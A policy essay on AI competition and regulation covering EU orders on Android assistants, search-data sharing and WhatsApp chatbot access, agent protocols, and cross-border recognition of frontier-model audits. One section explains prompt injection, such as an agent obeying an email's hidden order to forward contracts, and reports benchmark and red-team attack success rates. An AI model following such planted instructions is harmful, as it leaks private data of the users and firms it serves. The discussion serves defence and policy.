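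The decision covers 11 features, including the home button, wake words and the ability to operate other apps in the background. Google must open them to rivals free of charge, including on other manufacturers' phones. It must also give rivals any new functions of these features when its own services get them. Google must do most of this by 1 August 2027, but has another year to let several assistants listen for their wake words at once.

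Google may require an assistant to meet privacy, security and integrity standards before it can use five of the features. Those five include screen automation, in which the assistant operates apps as a person would, and central access to the data that apps store on the phone. Google must publish the final conditions and start taking applications by 1 May 2027, and each applicant must get a decision within four weeks. Independent bodies will certify assistants alongside Google.

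Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) objects that Google will still have too much control over its competitors. Google approves the outside certifiers, can revoke certificates and appoints the body that hears appeals. Some conditions are vague, such as being "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". In an earlier decision on Apple, the Commission refused to let a gatekeeper choose which companies benefit from Article 6(7). Giving Google more control here is defensible because an assistant that can operate a banking app is more dangerous than a competitor's headphones, but it is hard to see why Google should appoint the appeal body.

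Google has the opposite complaint. Its *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans* argues that assistants can already use Android's capabilities safely, with phone makers helping to vet them, and that the order gives outside apps powerful permissions without that check. Certification addresses much of this concern, but it does not cover live access to the microphone, camera and screen, which is missing from the list of five. Rivals get that access on the same user-consent conditions as Google, and many people tap "allow" without reading. Google could still rely on the DMA's general exception for measures strictly necessary to protect the system's integrity, but it would have to justify those measures.

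### Sharing what people search for

Google has had more than 90% of the European search market for decades, and it uses data on what people type and click to improve its results. The data helps most with unusual searches. If Google receives a query twice a week, a search engine with a hundredth of its users will receive it about once a year, which is not often enough to learn which result people wanted.

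Article 6(11) of the Digital Markets Act requires Google to share search data in anonymised form. According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* page on search data, Google's first offer removed 90–100% of unique queries and excluded AI chatbots, and rivals made no meaningful use of it. PPC Land reports that, in its full reasoning, the Commission also rejects Google's wish to base the price on the data's value and to limit each rival to three years of access.

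Under the July decision, a search engine or a chatbot with a search function qualifies to receive search data if it has at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU and has either served the EU for two years or raised more than €50 million. It can receive the data for up to five years, with a delay of at least a week after each search. It may use the data to improve its search service, as OpenAI can with ChatGPT's search results, but not to train a general-purpose model.

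To anonymise the data, Google must first remove names, internet addresses and exact times, so that nobody can readily link one person's searches together. It must then drop searches that are unusually long or contain rare terms, such as full names or account numbers. Finally, it must make the remaining details less precise until each user shares a location, device type and language with at least 999 others. Someone who knew only those three things about a neighbour would have at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking out that person's search.

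The words of a search can also help identify someone. "Divorce lawyer for village head teacher" contains no rare term, but in a small enough area it might point to one person. The Commission relies on contracts to reduce this remaining risk. Recipients must keep the data separate from other datasets and may not try to identify anyone. An independent auditor checks their safeguards before they receive any data, again within six months, and then every year.

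Google says the order would expose private searches to unfamiliar companies without users' knowledge or consent. The Commission can fairly reply that its design is stricter than many commercial data-sharing deals, but it has no good answer for what happens if the design fails, since nobody can recall a leaked dataset. Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026) reported Google's challenge on 29 September. Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data* reports that the company has appealed against both decisions. Google has also asked the EU's General Court to suspend the search order in the meantime, according to The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026). Unless the court suspends the order, sharing starts in January 2027.

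The United States has reached a similar remedy through the courts. In September 2025, after finding that Google had an illegal monopoly, Judge Amit Mehta ordered it to share search data with qualified competitors. He later declined to immediately pause the order, partly because the licence terms, privacy safeguards and list of qualified competitors were still "far from established", as MediaPost's *Judge Won't Immediately Pause Google Antitrust Order* reports. The EU has settled most of these details in advance. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Comments on the Proposed Measures for Google Search Data Sharing* (2026) calls the EU's measures a useful model for other jurisdictions.

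### Chatbots on WhatsApp

Until January 2026, people could talk to ChatGPT, Perplexity and smaller assistants such as Luzia on WhatsApp, through the interface businesses use to message their customers. On 15 October 2025 Meta, which owns WhatsApp, introduced terms that would ban general-purpose assistants from this interface starting on 15 January, while its own assistant, Meta AI, stayed on WhatsApp.

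Italy's competition authority was the first to act. It had been investigating since July 2025 whether Meta was abusing a dominant position by building Meta AI into WhatsApp and giving it more prominence than its rivals, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures*. It extended the case to the new terms on 25 November, and on 24 December it ordered Meta to suspend them while it investigated (Italian Competition Authority, 2025). Meta called the decision "fundamentally flawed" and said chatbots strained systems it had not designed for them, according to Republic World's *WhatsApp Told to End Contractual Terms That Could Shut Rival AI Chatbots* (2025).

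The European Commission opened its own investigation in December. In February it told Meta that it might impose interim measures, and on 4 March Meta readmitted the assistants for a fee. The Commission decided that the fee had the same effect as the ban. A fee for each message can easily have that effect, because many chatbot users pay nothing. If a platform charged five cents per answer, a user who received ten answers a day would cost the assistant's maker $15 a month.

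On 9 June the Commission gave Meta five working days to restore the old terms, including free access (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). The order lasts until the investigation ends or, at the latest, until June 2029. The Commission had last used this power in 2019. Ribera (2026), in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, said it was used again because the market could tip towards Meta before an ordinary case finished. The Italian and EU orders are both temporary, and neither is a ruling on whether Meta broke the law.

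Meta said it would appeal. In a statement quoted in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026), it complained that OpenAI and other very large companies will get a paid product for free, at the expense of the European businesses that pay for it. Meta's objection to the price is fair. The search-data order lets Google recover its costs, and a similar formula for WhatsApp would have addressed the complaint without shutting out small firms. Ribera replies that the Commission only restored what Meta had been doing voluntarily.

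The argument about technical strain is weaker. Meta could have reduced traffic by limiting how many messages each assistant sent, whereas banning every competitor's assistant also removes competition. The Commission rejected the argument too, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

### Taking your data elsewhere

A person in the EU who stops using a chatbot has a right under Article 20 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to a machine-readable copy of the personal data she provided. This clearly includes her prompts. European data protection authorities read "provided" to include records of her activity but not conclusions a company has drawn from them, so the company may not have to hand over an assistant's note that she is probably vegetarian. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) gives a stronger right that includes continuous access,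 but only for designated services, and Gemini was not among the eight Google services that the Commission designated in 2023.

Business customers can use the Data Act, whose rules on switching between cloud services have applied since September 2025. A customer has to give at most two months' notice. The provider must then normally complete the move within 30 days, or within seven months if a faster move is technically unfeasible. The Act covers services that offer on-demand access to a shared pool of scalable computing, including software run in the cloud. It does not name AI models, but a model sold through an API seems to fit that description. Northmoor's lawyers could dispute whether the Act covers borderline services, but probably not whether it covers the ordinary Heron API.

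The Act lets customers take the inputs and outputs of their use, but the provider can keep its own trade secrets and intellectual property. A prompt history is therefore legally easy to move, and because it is only text, it is technically easy too. Ten million words, a large archive for a small firm, take up roughly 60 megabytes, and any other model can process them. The new service may respond differently to the same instructions, so the firm should still test its most important prompts.

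Fine-tuning is different because it changes the model's weights. In a common method called low-rank adaptation, the developer leaves each large table of weights, W, as it is and trains two much smaller tables, B and A. The customised model then uses

W + BA.

If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it contains about 67 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, they contain 262,144 numbers in total, or 0.4% as many. A customer could download B and A quickly, but they would be useless without W, because they record only how to adjust those particular weights. A rival's model may have tables of different dimensions, and even if the dimensions match, weights in the same position will have different functions.

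The customer helped create B and A, so she might claim them under the Data Act. Northmoor would reply that they reveal trade secrets about Heron's design, and it would certainly not hand over W. She can move her training examples and tests, and use them to fine-tune another model at her own expense. A firm that expects to switch should keep both in its own files from the start, or fine-tune an open model, whose base weights it can take anywhere.

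### One request, from agent to tool

Moving between assistants is also easier if each can use the same tools. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024, standardises how an AI application connects to them. Suppose an employee asks Heron for last month's unpaid invoices:

1. The application running Heron contacts an MCP server, a program that exposes the accounting system, and receives a list of tools. Each has a name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it needs.
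2. The application gives Heron the list along with the employee's request.
3. Heron chooses the invoice search and fills in the dates and the word "unpaid".
4. The application checks whether Heron may do this, asks the employee if necessary, and sends the request with proof of what her account may see.
5. The server runs the search and returns 12 invoices, which the application adds to the text Heron is reading. Heron writes the answer.

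Connecting each of 10 assistants to each of 200 tools could take 2,000 separate connections, but if they all use a shared format, each maker builds only one connector and 210 are enough.

Agent2Agent (A2A), published by Google in April 2025, lets one agent delegate work to another. If Heron needs a collection agency to chase the invoices, its application reads the agency's "agent card", a file listing what the agency's agent can do, its address and how to log in, and then sends it a message. The agency's agent opens a numbered task, reports when it is working or needs more information, and returns the result. It need not reveal its model, tools or instructions. Companies like this, but an investigator with only Heron's logs might not be able to tell how the agency's agent did the work.

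Neither protocol now belongs to the company that wrote it. Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects, in June 2025. That December, Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new fund within the Linux Foundation that Anthropic set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block. MCP's maintainers still make the technical decisions. Large AI companies supply much of the money and engineering for both protocols, so they could still influence them despite this formal independence.

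The protocols do not settle who an agent is or whose authority it has. If an agent asks a bank to make a payment, the bank needs to know which company runs the agent, which customer it acts for, and how much that customer has allowed it to spend. In February 2026 NIST's CAISI began an initiative on standards for agents. NIST's cybersecurity centre also proposed a project on applying existing login and authorisation standards to agents, including how to record what each agent did. This work could let a bank block one misbehaving agent without blocking every agent from the same developer, but NIST cannot require anyone to use the results.

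A voluntary protocol spreads quickly when everyone gains from it, but it cannot force an unwilling company to give rivals access. WhatsApp had a working interface throughout, but rivals lost access because of a contract clause. A legal mandate can override such a clause, but it takes longer and may produce less uniformity. The Android decision leaves the technical design to Google, so a developer may have to build one connection for Android and another for the iPhone. The two approaches work best together, when the companies entitled to access by law can connect through a shared protocol.

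### What each connection costs in security

A language model reads its instructions and its data as one stream of text, so an agent summarising an inbox may follow an instruction hidden in an email, such as an order to forward the company's contracts. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The programmer Simon Willison has pointed out that the danger is greatest when an agent can see private data, read text written by strangers and send information out. An agent with five sources that strangers can write to and four ways of sending data has 20 routes for a leak, and adding one more of each raises the number to 30.

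*AgentDojo*, a 2024 benchmark by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, measures how often such attacks work. It gives agents 97 ordinary tasks, such as managing email and bank payments, and plants hostile instructions in the material they work with. The attacks succeeded against the best agents in fewer than 25% of cases. In January 2025, CAISI reported results from testing a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the same framework. The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time, while a new one developed for that model worked 81% of the time. Repeating attacks 25 times raised their average success rate from 57% to 80%.

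*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, a 2025 paper by Andy Zou and colleagues, describes a public competition in which people made 1.8 million attempts to break 22 agents. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3%, and larger and more capable models were not much more robust. All these models are now old, and current ones may resist better, but a low failure rate against last year's attacks would be poor evidence of that.

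Connections can also leak data without an attacker. In June 2025 the work-management company Asana took its MCP server offline after finding a flaw that could have shown one customer's data to another. The flaw affected about 1,000 customers.

The safest response is to limit what an agent can do if someone fools it. Heron's application could give it read-only access to invoices, require a person to approve payments and block messages to unknown addresses. A common protocol helps because every request passes through the application in the same format, so a company can log them all in one place. Reliable agent identities would also help investigators, and could have prevented METR's confusion over an agent's name after the July break-in. MCP makes such logging easier but doesn't guarantee it, and a company can still connect 50 tools without keeping a useful record.

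These risks are real, and they give a platform owner a plausible excuse for keeping competitors out. In *The DMA Compliance Trap*, Năsulea and Năsulea (2026) accuse the EU of making AI less secure through regulation. But Gemini reads the same hostile emails as any other assistant, so removing its competitors would leave much of the danger in place. The security case against a competitor depends on whether it is more likely to be fooled, which can be measured. CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as those built on the American models tested.

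The Android certification scheme could replace phrases such as "adequately hardened" with a test like that. An independent laboratory would run the same regularly updated attacks on every assistant, including Gemini. If Gemini followed planted instructions in 4% of trials, Google would have to admit a competitor that followed them in 3%, but could fairly refuse one that followed them in 20%.

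## Recognising standards and audits across borders

Northmoor sells one model, Heron, everywhere, with the same weights and mostly the same safeguards. From 1 January 2027, Northmoor will answer separately to California, New York, Illinois and the EU. A laboratory that tested Heron for a European regulator could send the results to Illinois, but Illinois would not have to rely on them.

Governments can reduce this duplication in four ways. A higher law can displace the others (pre-emption), as an act of Congress could do to the three state laws. Governments can keep their own laws but measure compliance against a common standard. They can accept one another's audits or certificates (mutual recognition). Or they can run parallel regimes and agree only on templates, so that a company can send the same completed form to several offices. Pre-emption saves companies the most work, but it needs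 a legislature with authority over all the jurisdictions involved, and no legislature has authority over both the United States and the European Union.

### Four sets of duties for one developer

The state laws are close relatives. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. For a large developer, the main duties compare as follows:

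| Duty | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Published in full, with limited redactions | Much as in California | Much as in California | Unredacted copy to the AI Office; public summary where needed to reduce risk |
| Report on a new model | Published by release | Much as in California | Much as in California | Detailed justification to the AI Office by release |
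| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Outside check | None required | None required | Yearly compliance audit from 2028 | Independent tests before release, with exceptions |

The Future of Privacy Forum says that New York and Illinois, unlike California, also require large developers to keep a current filing on their ownership and business details.

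One framework could satisfy all four if Northmoor wrote the version the EU Code requires, sent it to the AI Office, and published it with the secrets removed. But California's attorney general could then enforce every extra promise to the EU that appeared in the published version. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise a short framework for the states and a long, confidential one for the EU.

Northmoor could shorten its European model report to produce the public one the states want, which covers matters such as languages, intended uses and restrictions. But the American report would not contain enough to satisfy the AI Office.

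Incident reports are harder to combine than they look because laws define incidents differently. Suppose someone steals Heron's weights and nobody is hurt. Northmoor would have five days to tell the AI Office, but might not have to report to the states, because their definitions generally require actual harm. If Heron instead escapes its controls and someone dies, New York and Illinois require a report within 72 hours, the EU within ten days and California within 15. A single form filed within two days would meet every deadline in the table except California's 24 hours for imminent danger, but Northmoor's lawyers would still have to decide whether the event counted under each law.

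The outside checks have the least in common. The European evaluators' report would help the Illinois auditor confirm that Northmoor ran the tests it promised, but would not show whether the right managers approved the release.

California's SB 53 includes a recognition clause that covers only incident reporting. The state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter, and developers may then follow the federal rule instead. There is not yet a federal rule to designate.

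### The American fight over state laws

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports that Republicans were circulating similar language by November. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, has contested every such move since then. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports the group's view that neither a president nor an agency can erase state laws. The group is right about the president, whose orders bind federal officials and not state legislatures. An agency can sometimes displace state law, but only with authority from Congress, which has given no agency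 clear authority over frontier models.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a draft released in June by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, proposed a compromise between critics of state AI laws and safety groups. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would need an audit by a licensed outside auditor every six months. In return, for three years no state could enforce a law "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model. The audit requirement would also expire after three years unless Congress renewed it. Since the first audit would be due a year after enactment, each developer would undergo only four or five before the requirement expired.

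States would have kept their general laws and their rules on what happens after a model is deployed. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that many state laws are hard to classify this way. A rule about how companies offer chatbots to the public would probably survive, but one requiring companies to train their chatbots differently might not.

DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft could displace all three frontier laws. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Trahan's office called those laws "federalized" and also expected the draft to displace California's AB 2013, which makes developers disclose information about their training data. A critic in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* objected that the draft would replace a state floor with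 a federal ceiling. The White House, by contrast, was sceptical of any approach that put strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

### What the FRONTIER Act would leave to the states

The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act narrowed Section 9 after taking comments for seven weeks, according to a release carried by Capitol Releases. The section bars states from imposing duties on developers in three areas: disclosing how they manage catastrophic risk, having outsiders audit or verify that work, and reporting safety incidents to government. States could still regulate companies that deploy AI, protect minors and set conditions on their own purchases. Their attorneys general could also opt in to receive federal reports and sue developers that broke the federal rules.

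The change won over some critics. The Institute for Law & AI had opposed passing the June draft as written but supported passing a version with narrower pre-emption and stronger federal powers. Charlie Bullock, a researcher there, called the July bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", but said it still had flaws.

Three of the flaws are in section 9. The clause is narrower than the June version, but it has no end date and is loosely written. It stops states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations", and a court could read that phrase as leaving existing duties enforceable. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the clause's targets. If Congress means to displace those laws, the bill should name them.

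The second flaw is that the federal duties begin at 10^26 operations, but the bar on state duties covers AI models of any size. A state could not require the developer of a small distilled model to explain how it manages the risk that the model helps someone build a pathogen, even though the federal law would place no duties on that developer.

The third is timing. Section 9 sets no start date, so it would presumably apply from the day the bill became law, while developers would have a year to publish their first federal framework. So for up to a year, no American law would require Northmoor to have a published framework. Congress could fix this by letting each state duty lapse only when the matching federal duty begins.

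Some state law would probably survive, including California's SB 813, which puts no duty on developers, and AB 1405, which regulates auditors. SB 53's whistleblower protection should also survive, because section 9 covers disclosure by developers, not by their employees. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations, which would make SB 53's protection more important.

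Two proposals in the House may change all of this. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, with the full text still to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The same day, three other House members released an outline for a bipartisan AI safety bill (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

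### One rule or several experiments

In Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, Representative Scott Peters, a co-sponsor, argues for clear national standards instead of fifty separate ones. A frontier model is a national product. If California demanded a change to Heron's training, users in Texas would get the changed model without having voted for anyone who required it. A federal agency could also hire specialists whom few states could afford, and could read classified evidence about cyberattacks.

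The argument for letting states experiment is that nobody yet knows which rules work. Ziosi and her co-authors note that SB 53 has already inspired the laws in New York and Illinois. New York chose a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, and Illinois added an audit. If the Senate had kept the moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, Congress would be designing a national audit with no state about to try one.

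The complaint that state laws form a patchwork is also weaker for frontier models than for AI in general. Three states have passed frontier-model laws, the texts are nearly the same, and large developers can afford to comply with the few differences. The complaint would become a good one if 20 states each required their own audit. Congress could prevent that by making one audit valid nationwide, while still letting states set earlier deadlines for reporting incidents, which cost little to meet. A permanent bar on state requirements seems premature because the federal audits that would justify it have not started.

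### What governments have built together

The most practical work between countries has been on testing. The US, UK and several other governments formed a network of AI safety institutes in 2024, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In its first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, hallucination and multilingual ability. They found that minor differences in method could change the results. A second exercise, published in 2025, tested two models in ten languages. The models' safeguards were slightly weaker outside English, and the automatic graders made enough mistakes that people had to check their work. A third exercise tried out ways of testing agents for fraud, data leaks and hacking.

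These findings are more about tests than about models, and recognition depends on them. Suppose Heron breaks into a practice network in 10% of attempts. An institute that allows one attempt per network would record a success rate of 10%, while one that allows ten would record 65% if the attempts are independent (1 − 0.9^10). A regulator comparing the two reports might conclude that the institutes had tested different models. Joint work can go further once the methods match, as in July 2026, when the British and American institutes published a shared assessment of Kimi K3.

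None of these exercises produced a result that any regulator had to accept. ISO/IEC 42001 certificates are recognised abroad because national accreditation bodies accept one another's supervision of certifiers. But European standards bodies are writing a separate quality-management standard for the AI Act. The Act aims to prevent harm to people's health, safety and rights, whereas the ISO standard lets organisations set many of their own objectives.

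Under the G7's Hiroshima reporting framework, which the OECD launched in February 2025, companies answer the same questions about how they manage risk, and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations took part in the first round. A regulator could borrow the questions but should not treat the answers as an audit, because taking part is voluntary and the OECD does not verify the answers.

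The United States and China are at an earlier stage. Axios reported in September 2026 that they had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, and the US also announced a channel for reporting AI incidents. After the presidents met again in November, Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The two countries can use an incident channel without trusting each other's auditors, but they need to agree on what counts as an incident. The EU and the American states have not agreed on this either.

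### How medical-device regulators share an audit

Medical device makers also faced duplicate audits across borders, and five countries found a workable solution. Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program, one audit of a manufacturer's quality system serves the regulators of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States. The manufacturer hires a private auditing organisation, as a developer would under most proposals for auditing AI.

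The criteria are comparable because auditors use one checklist, based on an ISO standard, with each country's extra requirements added. The regulators jointly supervise the auditors, assessing each auditing organisation before and after recognising it. They also share the audit findings. Auditors grade each fault on a common scale, send the regulators their reports, and must warn them of the most serious problems within five working days.

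Each country still decides what to do with the result, and none has to approve a device because another has. Canada requires the audit for most types of device. The US regulator accepts the audit in place of its own routine inspections, but can still inspect a factory whenever it suspects a problem.

An AI version could save money and, more importantly, a good deal of auditors' time, since auditors are so scarce. Suppose an outside review of Northmoor costs $5 million and four-fifths of the work, such as reading test logs and checking the security of the weights, would be the same anywhere. Four separate reviews would cost $20 million, while one full review with three local supplements of $1 million each would cost $8 million.

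AI regulators lack all three features. Compliance audits in Illinois and adequacy assessments under the federal bill would apply different tests. California has until 2028 to set criteria for designating assessors, and the Commerce Department has no licensing power until Congress passes a bill. The EU AI Act allows foreign bodies to certify high-risk systems if their country has an agreement with the EU, but this provision does not cover frontier models.

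Confidential findings may be the hardest part of recognising audits across borders. An assessor's report on Heron could describe a way around its safeguards that still works, and each extra regulator that holds a copy adds to the risk of a leak. The June draft would have exempted audit reports from American freedom-of-information requests, which would help. But the American government classifies its threshold for dangerous cyber capabilities, so an American official might be unable to tell a European colleague why a model passed.

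### The most lenient certifier

Recognition lets a developer choose a lenient regulator as well as a lenient auditor. If each of the four markets required its own approval, Northmoor would have to satisfy the strictest regulator to sell Heron in all of them, but if one approval covered all four, it would only have to satisfy the most lenient.

Medical devices also show the risk of relying on certificates from other countries. In the EU, a certificate from an approved body in one member state allows a device to be sold in all of them. In 2012 journalists from the BMJ and the *Daily Telegraph* invented a dangerous hip implant and found certifiers willing to approve it. The EU responded by having national authorities and the Commission inspect certifiers jointly. With AI, governments would face an added temptation to be lenient, because a country with one leading developer might hesitate to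 fail its only model.

Random re-checks by the other countries would help catch wrongful approvals. Suppose a lenient body approves ten models a year, three of them wrongly, and the other countries re-examine two at random. They have a 53% chance of picking at least one of the wrongly approved models in the first year, and 78% over two years. That would deter a body that stood to lose its recognition, provided the other countries were prepared to withdraw it.

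Regulators could avoid much of the danger by accepting one another's test results before they accept one another's judgments. Illinois could use a British measurement of how often Heron breaks into a network and still decide for itself whether Northmoor had kept its promises. Every country should also keep the power to stop a model that another has approved, since a certifier's mistake in London could lead to a blackout in Chicago.
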